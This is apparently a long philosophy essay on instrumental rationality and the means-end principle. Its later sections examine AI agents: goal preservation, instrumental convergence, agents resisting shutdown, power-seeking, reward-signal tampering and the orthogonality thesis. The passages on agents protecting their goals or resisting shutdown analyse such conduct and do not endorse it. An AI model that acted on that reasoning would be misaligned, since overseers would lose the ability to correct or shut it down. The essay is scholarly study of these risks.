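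Dreier's regress suggests that nobody can give reasons to a person who does not already accept the means-end principle, which might still seem to set that principle apart. Schmidt replies that even if no soup is any good without salt, a good soup may need other ingredients. Similarly, practical reasoning might be impossible without the means-end principle and still be subject to norms on ends. Someone who claims that the means-end principle is the only norm therefore has at least as much to explain as someone who adds norms on ends.

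### Whether norms on ends fit into the natural world

Schmidt shows that we should not accept instrumentalism by default, but instrumentalists can still argue for their "that's it" clause. Schmidt sets aside what may be their best argument, that norms on ends are hard to reconcile with naturalism (roughly, the view that the world contains only the kinds of things the sciences could describe).

J. L. Mackie's *Ethics* (1977) contains the best-known version of this argument. Mackie thought an objective moral requirement would be unlike anything else we know of, because it would apply to everyone, whatever they wanted. Advice about means looks much less mysterious. Ann should see a dentist because she wants her toothache to stop and dentists can stop toothaches, and psychology and medicine can explain both facts.

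An example in Schroeder's *Précis of Slaves of the Passions* (2010) shows why this contrast is attractive. Ronnie likes dancing, Bradley can't stand it, and there will be dancing at a party tonight. The dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley, and the explanation seems to lie in their psychology. If all reasons work this way, it is hard to see how anything could be a reason for everyone, whatever they are like.

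Bernard Williams reached a similar result from a claim about motivation. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from the motives she already has. His example is Owen Wingrave, a character from Henry James whose family insists that he join the army. Owen has no desire to be a soldier and hates everything about military life. Williams thought that if none of Owen's motives could lead him to enlist, he had no reason to.

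Williams's condition does not by itself rule out norms on ends. Christine Korsgaard replied in 1986 that what the condition excludes depends on what sound deliberation includes. If practical reason sets requirements on ends, then sound deliberation could bring anyone to respect them, whatever motives she started with. So we can't use Williams's condition to exclude such requirements unless we already know there are none. Williams could fairly ask Korsgaard to describe the deliberation that would change Owen's mind, but that would only make their burdens of proof equal.

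In *The Authority of Reason*, Hampton (1998) attacks the other half of Mackie's contrast, the idea that norms about means are easy to explain. Ann's desire and the facts about dentists settle what would happen if she went, but they do not obviously settle that she ought to go. Saying that the means-end principle binds only people who want to be rational doesn't help, since it would then not apply to anyone who didn't care about being rational. The principle seems to apply to people whatever they want, just as moral requirements are supposed to. Hampton concludes that norms about means have "the same mysterious objective authority that attends the categorical imperative", Kant's term for a command that does not depend on anyone's desires. As *Against All Reason?* explains, rationalists then argue that once we have accepted one such norm, we have no principled reason to reject others.

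Korsgaard uses a similar strategy. According to *Practical Nihilism*, she argues that for any reason an instrumentalist can give against a Kantian, a nihilist can give a matching one against the instrumentalist. If she and Hampton are right, a naturalist cannot use Mackie's argument to reject norms on ends while keeping the means-end principle.

In *Cudworth and Normative Explanations*, Schroeder (2005) thinks that Hampton and Korsgaard rely on a hidden assumption, which he finds in an argument by the seventeenth-century philosopher Ralph Cudworth. Cudworth was attacking the view that people ought to do things only because God commands them. He thought that God's commands must create obligations, when a passer-by's do not, because people already ought to obey God. God could not create that earlier obligation by command, since the command would have no force unless the obligation already existed.

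The assumption, which Schroeder calls the Standard Model, is that a fact can make it true that someone ought to do one thing only by making that thing a way of doing something else she ought to do anyway. It fits some cases well. Rachel's poetry professor has told her to write every morning about whatever she is thinking about. On Thursday she is thinking about Phil's smile, so she ought to write about Phil's smile, because she already had to write about whatever was on her mind. If Ann's case works the same way, her toothache gives her a reason only because she already ought to take the means to her ends. That would be the categorical requirement Hampton describes.

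But explanations do not always have this structure. Marcus is north of Chicago because he is in Milwaukee. This explanation doesn't require some other place that he would be north of wherever he was. To be north of Chicago just is to be somewhere north of Chicago, and Milwaukee is. Schroeder calls this a constitutive explanation, and he thinks followers of Hume can give one too. In his own theory, to have a reason just is to have a psychology with the relevant feature, so Ronnie can have a reason without a prior duty to satisfy his desires. Hubin's account of rational advisability has the same structure. *Against All Reason?* also avoids a general norm about means, by deriving each requirement to take a means from the particular desire it serves.

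The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Schroeder's *Slaves of the Passions* describes a problem for followers of Hume. They can look incoherent if they say that our reason to serve our desires itself depends on a desire, and chauvinistic if they say it is the only reason that does not. A constitutive explanation lets them avoid both charges.

Schroeder also has a strong argument against treating the Standard Model as the only one. If it were, any difference in what two people ought to do would have to be explained by something that everyone ought to do. Many people find it easier to see why John, who likes skiing, ought to ski than why everyone, whatever they are like, ought to give money to famine relief. They may be wrong to find the second more puzzling, but on the Standard Model their puzzlement would be incoherent. Cudworth's argument also proves far too much for such a short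 argument, since it would refute any theory that offers one explanation for everything we ought to do, including the theory that we ought to do whatever brings about the most good.

So Hampton and Korsgaard have not shown that naturalists must treat the two kinds of norm alike. Schroeder's criticism shows that a naturalistic account of reasons for means is possible in principle, but not that such an account is true, so it does not restore Mackie's contrast either. Richard Price, who took up Cudworth's argument in the eighteenth century, had a separate objection to reductions of this kind. He argued that if "right" just meant "commanded by God", it would be absurd to ask whether it is right to obey God's commands, and the question plainly isn't absurd. Schroeder answers that this kind of objection is inconclusive against theories about what a property is, as opposed to what a word means. People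 could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is.

Rationalists can give constitutive explanations as well. One of Schroeder's own examples is the view that for someone to be required to do something just is for it to bring about the most good. A naturalist may find goodness as puzzling as obligation, but a hedonist could replace goodness with the balance of pleasure over pain. Everyone would then have a reason not to aim at agony for its own sake, and that reason would consist of facts no stranger than Ann's desire to be rid of her toothache. Michael Smith, in *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), looks instead to the nature of agency for a basis on which to criticise people's final desires.

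A naturalist who wants to keep only norms about means therefore has to show that desires provide a better reduction than the alternatives do. The case of Ronnie and Bradley is some evidence for this, but other cases are evidence against it. If a child is drowning in a pond, few people would check what a passer-by wants before deciding whether he has a reason to pull her out.

Schroeder tries to accommodate such cases within a theory based on desire. He thinks almost any action promotes some desire at least slightly, so people have reasons to do a great many things. In his view, a person even has a reason to eat their car, because it contains some nutrients. He denies that a reason's weight is proportional to the strength of the desire behind it or to how well the action promotes that desire. Everyone could therefore have weighty reasons to be moral, whatever they care about most.

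The review gives a reason to doubt that Schroeder can separate weight from promotion. Suppose you have a 50 per cent chance of getting what you want. On his account, you have no reason to do something that would lower the chance to 49 per cent, but some reason to do something that would raise it to 51 per cent. You therefore have more reason to do the action that promotes the desire better, and we can construct a similar case for any two actions that promote a desire to different degrees. If weight follows promotion in general, someone whose desires kindness would do little to promote has only a weak reason to be kind. Many rationalists would take that result as evidence against basing reasons on desires.

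## What having a goal requires of an AI agent

Programmers can write a chess program's scoring formula and search without explaining why an agent should take the means to its ends, because the program, unlike a person, can't question this. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this way of building AI the standard model, in which engineers build a machine to optimise for an objective they supply and count it as intelligent to the extent that it achieves that objective.

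For such a machine, the means-end principle describes what the search does and is not a norm the machine could accept or reject. The machine can't do what Ann did when she wanted her toothache to stop but rejected the rule that would have sent her to the dentist. If the search keeps choosing low-scoring moves, the program has a bug, and a programmer changes the code without needing to give the program a reason. The justificatory sense of "default" therefore doesn't apply between the engineers and the machine. The engineers still need a reason to build a machine with that objective, and that reason has to show that the objective is worth achieving.

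Russell thinks the standard model is a mistake, because people cannot state everything they care about in an objective. In one of his examples, quoted by Thorstad (2026) in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because testing drugs on everyone is the fastest way to find a cure. The system chooses the best means to its objective, and the disaster happens because the objective leaves out other things people care about.

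Thorstad replies that we can't assume future systems will receive their goals as bare formulas. He gave the language model GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused, saying that the point of a cure is to save lives and end suffering. The refusal shows that the model can recognise what the instruction left out, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would do in the middle of a long task, where training may have rewarded results more than good explanations. Still, Thorstad is right that the standard model describes such systems poorly. Nobody wrote an objective into GPT-4o, so we have to establish whether it has a goal, and what that goal is, before asking how well it chooses means to achieve it.

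### Evidence that a system has a goal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suggestion that instrumental rationality, or some tendency towards it, is partly constitutive of intention, desire or action. Applied to machines, the argument goes like this:

1. We have grounds for saying that a system has a goal only if its behaviour tends to bring that goal about.
2. A system whose behaviour tends to bring a goal about takes suitable means to it at least some of the time.
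3. So any system that we have grounds for crediting with a goal is instrumentally rational to some extent.

If a programmer types "deliver the parcels" into a file that no part of a robot's software ever reads, few people would say that the robot now has the goal of delivering parcels. This example counts against one objection to the first premise, which is that a goal is an internal state that a system could have even if it never affected what the system did.

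How much rationality does the argument establish? A delivery robot, for example, might start ten blocks from its destination on a long, straight street and drive one block toward or away from it at each junction. If it always drives toward the destination, it arrives after ten moves. If it drives toward the destination 60 per cent of the time and away from it 40 per cent of the time, it gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 blocks closer per move on average, so it needs an average of 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 moves.

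This is a bad delivery robot, but it drifts towards the address on the parcel, and if someone changes the address, it drifts towards the new one. That is a good reason to say that its goal is to deliver the parcel. At 50 per cent, the drift disappears, so we no longer have that reason. Any success rate between 50 and 100 per cent is compatible with having the goal, and we can't use the constitutive argument to predict where in that range a robot will be, so we have to measure it.

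Choosing the goal to fit the behaviour does not strengthen the argument, because no robot could then fail. If the robot's goal this morning was to take exactly the route it took, it succeeded whatever that route was. We also could not use that goal to predict what the robot will do with this afternoon's parcel.

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay about a robot that shoots blue things with a laser, makes a similar complaint. People who think the robot's goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world have trouble explaining why it fires at a blue hologram. The essay compares adding an exception for holograms to overfitting a curve. It concludes that the robot "is not maximizing or minimizing anything" and just runs a program that makes it shoot whatever looks blue.

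The delivery robot also runs a program, so running a program can't be enough to show that a machine has no goals. A better test is whether the machine finds another way when its usual means stops working. If someone closes the road and the robot gets there through the side streets, its goal explains this behaviour, and a fixed list of turns does not. The laser robot has no other method when shooting fails. Most machines probably fall between these two.

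It can also be unclear from a learned system's behaviour which goal it has. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When they moved it to places with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. If its goal was to open chests, it had become very bad at taking the means to that goal. If it had instead learned to collect keys for their own sake, it was good at taking the means to an end its designers never intended. Both goals led to much the same behaviour in training, where the agent needed every key it could get. An estimate of a system's instrumental rationality therefore depends on an assumption about its goal, and evidence for that assumption has to come from varying the circumstances.

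### Whether an agent may drop its goal

If the delivery robot does have a goal, does the means-end principle require it to keep that goal? Omohundro and Bostrom both thought that a rational agent would usually protect its goals from change, because an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to protect its goals.

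An agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. This is the timing problem. Suppose that on Monday evening a robot has the goal of delivering ten parcels on Tuesday, but then replaces it with the goal of sorting bottles. On Tuesday it sorts bottles, and the parcels stay in the depot. The robot never failed to take the means to a goal it had, because no delivery was due on Monday and it no longer had the delivery goal on Tuesday.

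Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, their name for instrumental rationality, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends on the basis of reasons. If there were good reasons to deliver the parcels, the robot may have been ends-irrational to switch. But writers who expect almost any superintelligent agent to protect its goals can't appeal to such reasons, because their argument is supposed to work whatever the agent's ends are.

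The argument resembles the wide-scope reading of the means-end principle, on which the student who isn't studying can become coherent by giving up on the exam. But it doesn't depend on that reading, because the narrow-scope requirement also stops applying once someone no longer has the end.

The obvious reply is that the robot went wrong on Monday. It still had the goal that day and knew the parcels would go out on Tuesday only if it kept the goal until then. Keeping the goal was therefore a necessary means, and the robot chose not to take it. Similarly, a student who intends to sit an exam in the morning but deliberately switches off her alarm is already incoherent that night, before she has missed the exam.

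Defenders of the timing problem answer that keeping a goal is unlike other means. The student still has her goal when she sleeps through the exam, but by the time the parcels are late, the robot no longer has a goal that the delay could frustrate. But the means-end principle requires an agent to take the means to its goal, not to achieve it. An agent that does nothing violates the principle even if it achieves its goal by luck. So it is hard to see why it should matter whether the robot still has the goal when the parcels are late.

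The reply is strongest when some time passes between the decision and the change. If the robot decides at six o'clock to erase its goal at midnight, for six hours it intends to deliver the parcels but has arranged not to. That seems incoherent on either reading of the principle. If it gives up the goal at six instead, there may be no moment when it both has the goal and refuses the means. People give up goals this way all the time without seeming irrational.

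Even then, the robot might be at fault over the two days taken together. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Someone who means to write a book but takes every day off might be an example, since no single day off does any harm. But such a theory also has to allow people to change their minds. Haase objects that Tenenbaum's theory seems to make it irrational to abandon all of one's particular ends. Even if that is irrational, the robot did not do it, because it gave up one end and adopted another.

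The timing problem concerns what rationality requires, but what a robot will do depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose a robot's goal is to deliver parcels, and it could change that goal to sorting bottles. On Tuesday it could either deliver ten parcels or sort forty bottles, and each goal awards one point per item. One design scores Tuesday by the goal the robot has now. Keeping the goal gets ten points and changing it gets none, so the robot keeps it. Another design scores Tuesday by whatever goal the robot will have on Tuesday. Keeping the goal still gets ten points, but changing it gets forty, so the robot changes it.

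The two robots are equally good at finding the option with the highest score, so we can't infer from this ability whether a machine will protect its goal. People who expect goal preservation usually have the first design in mind, and they are right about that design. Engineers also have good reason to avoid the second, because a robot that kept switching to easier goals would deliver few parcels. With a learned system, however, nobody chooses between the designs directly.

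### Useful means and likely behaviour

Bostrom lists goal preservation as a convergent instrumental goal, along with self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. His instrumental convergence thesis is that these would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Russell illustrates self-preservation with a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

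Several philosophers have objected to the thesis's step from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him, but he won't try to become one because he would rather have the time it would take. He argues that even if a superintelligent agent could acquire money and power very easily, doing so could still involve things it doesn't want, and if its desires could be anything, we don't know what those things would be.

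In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies the objection to agents that might resist being switched off. Suppose the delivery robot wants to deliver parcels and to do what its operator says. Avoiding shutdown would help it deliver parcels but would mean disobeying its operator. To predict what the robot will do, we need to know all its goals and how much weight it gives each. Prediction is even harder in the cases that worry people most, because an existential catastrophe would prevent an agent from achieving many of the goals it might have.

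The same paper discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under his assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent it from being pressed. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the consequences. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a robot that strongly dislikes interfering with its button, so it cannot show that such robots would be rare or hard to build.

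A defender of Bostrom can accept all this and restate his thesis in terms of an agent's overall ranking of possible outcomes. Even an agent with many goals may have such a ranking, which takes its scruples into account. The question would then be whether surviving and gaining resources and power would lead to better outcomes on most such rankings.

### What it is to promote a goal

According to Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, convergence arguments are unclear at an earlier point, about what it means to promote a goal. Almost everyone agrees that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of its goals. Bostrom's argument therefore needs the premise that acquiring extreme levels of resources would promote almost any goal.

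The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. This requires a baseline for comparison. Sharadin considers three baselines and finds a counterexample to each.

| An action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than... | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| doing nothing would | Artie will get a job if he does nothing and lose it if he follows up on his application. Doing nothing gets him the job but can't be more likely to do so than doing nothing. |
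| not doing that action would | Artie will get the job if he emails either the chair or the dean, and if he doesn't email the chair he will email the dean. Emailing the chair guarantees him the job but makes it no more likely. |
| it was just before the action | Artie will probably publish regularly, so his chance of tenure is about 91 per cent. If he publishes only sporadically it falls to 75 per cent, so this counts as working against tenure, though with no publications he would have almost no chance. |

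Sharadin's solution is to compare actions with each other. Doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal if the goal is more likely to be achieved given the first action than given the second:

Doing φ rather than ψ promotes G if and only if pr(G | φ) > pr(G | ψ).

Publishing sporadically rather than never promotes Artie's goal of getting tenure, and publishing sporadically rather than regularly does not.

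This changes what a convergence argument can show. Suppose a man called Brett is more likely to achieve almost any goal he might have if he eats people than if he eats poison. He then has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but that is no reason to fear him unless he is likely to have nothing else to eat.

Sharadin thinks the argument about resources has the same weakness. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but a reason to do so is dangerous only if an agent has no third option. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be much more worrying, but many goals don't provide one. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world fit the goal better. If the goal is to count all the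 sand on a beach, for example, counting 99 per cent of it fits the goal better than counting half. He argues that this view doesn't support Bostrom's conclusion either.

The gum example makes the point look easier than it is. Bostrom often had open-ended goals in mind, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. More resources nearly always help with those goals, and they can help slightly even with a limited one. A robot that has to deliver one parcel by noon might have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding with one van and a slightly better chance with a second van on standby. Getting the second van would then promote the robot's goal on Sharadin's definition.

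But such a reason is weak, and Sharadin expects that most dangerous convergent reasons would be too. Whether the robot gets the second van depends on what it would have to give up for the van and on what else it could do. A definition of promotion isn't enough to settle this, because we also need to compare all the robot's options according to everything it wants.

### Agents with unknown goals

Gallow makes this comparison with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He grants for the sake of argument that she has desires and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He represents them with a function D that assigns a number, D(W), to each way the world could turn out, W. The better W satisfies her desires, the higher the number. We have no reason to expect any one W to score higher than another, and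 learning one score doesn't help us predict the others. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected score.

If Sia makes only one decision, then given any two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one. For example, she is as likely to prefer acquiring resources as leaving them alone. This result does little to undermine Bostrom's thesis, because resources and survival are supposed to help an agent with what it does later, and this case includes no later decisions.

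Gallow therefore also considers sequences of decisions. In a simple case, Sia first decides whether to keep or change her desires, then chooses between two prizes, a and b. If she changes her desires, the new ones will make her choose a.

Suppose first that she cares only about which prize she gets. Half the time she prefers a, and it makes no difference to her whether she changes her desires, because she will get a anyway. Half the time she prefers b, and she can get it only by keeping her desires. If she tosses a coin when she is indifferent, the probability that she keeps them is

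½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾.

Now suppose that she may also care whether her desires change. There are three possible results: she keeps her desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If their scores come independently from the same distribution, each of the three is equally likely to have the highest score. Two of them involve keeping her desires, so she keeps them with probability ⅔. (Gallow concludes only that the probability is more than half. The exact figures follow from the added assumptions about coin tosses and identical distributions.)

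This partly supports Bostrom's claim about goal preservation. It doesn't answer Southan and colleagues' argument, because Sia judges both branches by the desires she has now, like the robot that judges Tuesday by the goal it had on Monday.

Sia tends to keep her desires because this gives her current self two results to choose from instead of one. For the same reason, she favours any choice that leads to more choices. If Gallow offers her a different prize on each of five successive days and she can take only one, she will take the first only if it is her favourite of the five, so she has an 80 per cent chance of waiting.

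Whether this biases Sia towards survival depends on which option leaves more choices open. If staying switched on would leave her with two possible results and shutdown with one, she has a ⅔ chance of preferring to stay on, by the same calculation as before. But Gallow describes a game in which the dangerous option leads to more choices. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she lives, she gets the same choice again, and so on. With random desires, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option at the start. Gallow concludes that instrumental rationality creates some bias towards keeping one's desires, keeping options open and leaving less to chance, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

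Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the convergence thesis. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Like Gallow, he considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has randomly generated goals, but he assumes less about how those goals arise. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the agent's favourite, that no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes.

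Suppose such an agent must choose between two positions. If the first offers every lottery that the second does and some others too, the agent is more likely to choose the first, though not certain to, because the extra lotteries may be of no use to it. But if the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as a large supply of money or energy might, the agent will choose it with probability 1, and would even accept a small risk or sacrifice to get it.

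Tarsney applies this to survival. An agent that survives can sit idle, with roughly the same results as if it had been destroyed, or it can do many other things. So survival offers at least as wide a range of lotteries as destruction, and usually a wider one. This involves some idealisation, as Tarsney acknowledges, because it treats being switched off and sitting idle as the same outcome, which a robot that cares about obeying a shutdown order would not do.

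In an ordinary shutdown, though, the robot has far more options if it stays on, so the case is more like Tarsney's than Gallow's roulette. Without further information, we should expect an agent of this kind to prefer survival more often than not. Gallow's game shows that this preference comes from the options, and that it can disappear or reverse when staying on doesn't give the robot more of them.

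Tarsney also proves that we cannot rank every pair of positions by power in a way that predicts which one such agents will choose. His proof uses an example, shown here with ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome and get each of the other nine with equal probability. In position B, it can give one outcome a probability of 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

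| Agent | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The agent that is easy to please chooses A to avoid its one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please chooses B to get its one good outcome. We can't say which position an agent will regard as more powerful unless we know which kind of agent it is. Most real choices are probably like this, since taking one option usually closes off others.

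The exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position offers more, so nearly every such agent would be tempted by it unless the downsides were large or its prospects were already very good. If future AI systems instead have to live among many others of similar strength, as people do, Tarsney thinks convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do. He adds that seeking power need not mean taking it from anyone else. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept any toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

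These results all describe agents whose goals we know nothing about. Gallow remarks that if people train an agent for a task, it may well be more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. Tarsney says he has given no argument for treating the goals of actual AI systems as random, and that those systems might predictably have values that make them dislike seeking power. He also points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry people a great deal. He is right, but a probability based on complete ignorance should change once there is evidence. If developers have trained a delivery robot for months to accept new instructions, and have tested whether it still does so when refusing would get more parcels delivered, their results are a better guide to what it will do than Sia's two-in-three chance of keeping her desires.

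## Whether the orthogonality thesis depends on the asymmetry

Sia could want anything because Gallow drew her desires at random. People who think a real superintelligent machine could also want almost anything usually rely on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

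The orthogonality thesis resembles the asymmetry in treating means and ends differently. If it depended on the asymmetry, the objections of Schmidt, Hampton and Korsgaard would count against it too, and much of the case for worrying about AI would rest on a contested claim about practical reason.

The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for complicated goals. A system may not count as having a goal unless the goal affects its decisions, which also takes some processing power. A machine that can rewrite itself and has an urgent goal of becoming stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

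### Intelligence as skill with means

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "something like instrumental rationality", which he explains as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for more than this. He stipulates this definition because he wants to predict what machines would do, which requires knowing how capable they are but not whether their behavior is rational in a wider sense. A machine could fail every test of prudence and morality and still be very powerful.

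The definition therefore does not imply that ends are beyond rational criticism. Bostrom thinks that Parfit's Tuesday man could be highly intelligent, but he takes no position on whether the man is irrational. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also says in *Orthogonality Thesis* that the thesis is descriptive. Someone can claim that a paperclip-maximising machine could exist without favouring paperclips or implying that all moral views are equally unjustified.

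The orthogonality thesis could be true even if the asymmetry were false. Suppose practical reason forbids turning a planet into paperclips, and this prohibition needs no more defence than the means-end principle does. A machine could still turn a planet into paperclips efficiently, though it would be irrational to do so. The thesis doesn't support the asymmetry either. Some murderers are intelligent, yet philosophers still disagree about whether practical reason forbids murder.

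### Beliefs that motivate

Bostrom discusses another idea of Hume's, the Humean theory of motivation, on which a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. This theory is about what moves people, whereas the asymmetry is about what they ought to do. It would help Bostrom answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover that turning people into paperclips is wrong, and that believing this would be enough to make it stop. If beliefs cannot motivate on their own, the machine could believe it is wrong and still do it.

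Bostrom does not want to depend on this theory, so he gives three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if beliefs can motivate. One is that the machine might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation from its moral beliefs. People often act against their moral beliefs, so anyone who rejects this possibility has to explain why such beliefs would become irresistible in a more intelligent agent.

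Alternatively, a machine might be highly intelligent without having the motivating beliefs. This is harder to accept if the machine has to deal with people, because it would need to predict what they will object to. But an anthropologist can predict which foods a community will refuse without believing that anyone ought to refuse them. A machine might likewise predict moral judgements without making any.

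Finally, someone might build a highly intelligent system in which nothing corresponds to human beliefs and desires. A theory about whether beliefs motivate would not apply to it. But such a system may not have a final goal, unless it could find another way to the same result, as the delivery robot did when someone closed the road.

Bostrom makes a larger concession by supposing that there are objective moral facts, that any fully rational agent would grasp them, and that nobody can fully grasp them without being motivated to act on them. Even then, he argues, a machine could be excellent at planning but lack the faculty it would need to grasp these facts.

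In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defends a similar position against an argument by Olle Häggström. The argument combines moral realism (there are objective moral truths), the claim that we can know these truths, and moral internalism (anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it). On these assumptions, a superintelligence would know what is right and therefore be motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

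Dung replies that internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a professor of ethics gives excellent moral advice but has no inclination to follow it. Internalists allow that such a person could exist, but they say she is not sincerely judging that she ought to do what she advises. They can say the same of a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but the machine would be just as dangerous.

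These replies save the thesis by limiting it to planning ability. It remains possible that any superintelligence that was fully rational in a philosopher's sense would be good. Müller and Cannon object that another premise in the standard argument for existential risk needs "intelligence" to mean more than skill at choosing means to an end.

### Armstrong's argument

Bostrom's three routes show how the thesis could survive an objection, but not that it is true. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues directly for the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex to use and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He excludes, for example, any goal so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what it was, and the goal of becoming much less efficient.

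Armstrong begins with idealised agents such as AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximises reward. No computer could run AIXI, but in theory it is about as good at getting reward as any agent could be. Armstrong pairs each measurable goal with a reward signal that the agent receives for achieving it. If the rule for giving rewards changes, AIXI pursues the new goal just as well.

One problem with this step, as Yudkowsky points out, is that AIXI-tl, a computable version of AIXI, can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. If it is rewarded for making diamonds, the diamonds are a means to the reward, and it would presumably tamper with the signal if that were easier. So AIXI shows that an ideal agent could serve any measurable goal, but not that it could have any such goal as its final goal. Armstrong's other idealised agent avoids this problem.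 He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that predicts the future and advises an obedient agent inside the universe. The agent's goal could be to make diamonds, and the advice would be as good for that goal as for any other.

Armstrong then turns to agents that could physically exist. He imagines an ideal agent with some goal, G, designing a machine to achieve G in our world. The machine could exist even though its designer could not. But the machine might not have G as its own goal, since the best machine for making paperclips might be one that wants praise and gets it for making paperclips. Armstrong partly addresses this problem with an undemanding test for goals. He counts an agent as having a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, an agent that ends up making ice cream wherever it starts has ice cream among its goals.

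Anyone who denies Armstrong's claim has to say that there is some goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. He draws out what else this person must accept:

- A being with unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design such an algorithm.
- A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and huge resources.
- No rich and highly motivated society, human or alien, could achieve G itself.
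- No pattern of reinforcement learning and no evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent with goal G.

These claims all follow from the original denial, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. But any reason to doubt one of them is also a reason to doubt the denial. The claim about human societies is the easiest to doubt, because a rich country would probably manage to fill a valley with paperclips if someone offered it enough money.

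In an earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong wrote that until someone produces such a goal, with strong arguments, we can assume the thesis holds in theory. He was writing against people who take it for granted that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality, and wanted them to argue for it. This puts a burden of proof on his opponents, but the burden concerns which machines could exist, not which norms need a defence, and Armstrong gives arguments for placing it on them.

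For machines that people could actually build, he makes the weaker claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on their final goals. One of his arguments starts from an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask about each of its options and choose the one that best served G. The human-level AI would still have to think of the options, so the combined system might fall short of superintelligence, but any shortfall need not depend on its goal.

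Armstrong also distinguishes two ways in which his claim could fail. All superintelligences that people design might end up with one of a small set of goals, or there might be large categories of goals that none of them could have. He thinks the first is very unlikely, because designers who foresaw it would try to prevent it. He admits that his arguments are weaker against the second possibility.

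### Whether the thesis is trivial

People use the orthogonality thesis to make at least three claims. Let i stand for a level of intelligence, and g and h for final goals.

Possible: for any i and g, a system with intelligence i and goal g could exist.

Equally easy: for any i, g and h, cost(i, g) = cost(i, h).

Independent: for any i and g, among the systems people train, pr(g | i) = pr(g).

Suppose developers train 100 weaker models and 100 stronger ones, and 60 of the weaker models and 95 of the stronger ones have the final goal of helping their users. Goals are then not independent of intelligence, but the five other stronger models are enough to show that a highly intelligent model can have a different final goal.

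Bostrom and Armstrong mainly argue that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal. This claim uses part of the constitutive default, because a system that never took any means to a goal would not have that goal. It does not need the justificatory default, since a machine can have an end that reason forbids, or the predictive default, since the claim can be true even if nobody ever builds such a machine. It does require that agents can have bad ends. Korsgaard's view that agents are committed to the moral law allows this, because agents can break a law they are committed to, as a chess player can miss a checkmate. If a philosopher went further and denied that a paperclip maximiser is an agent, Bostrom's wording would be wrong, but a machine that made paperclips would still be possible.

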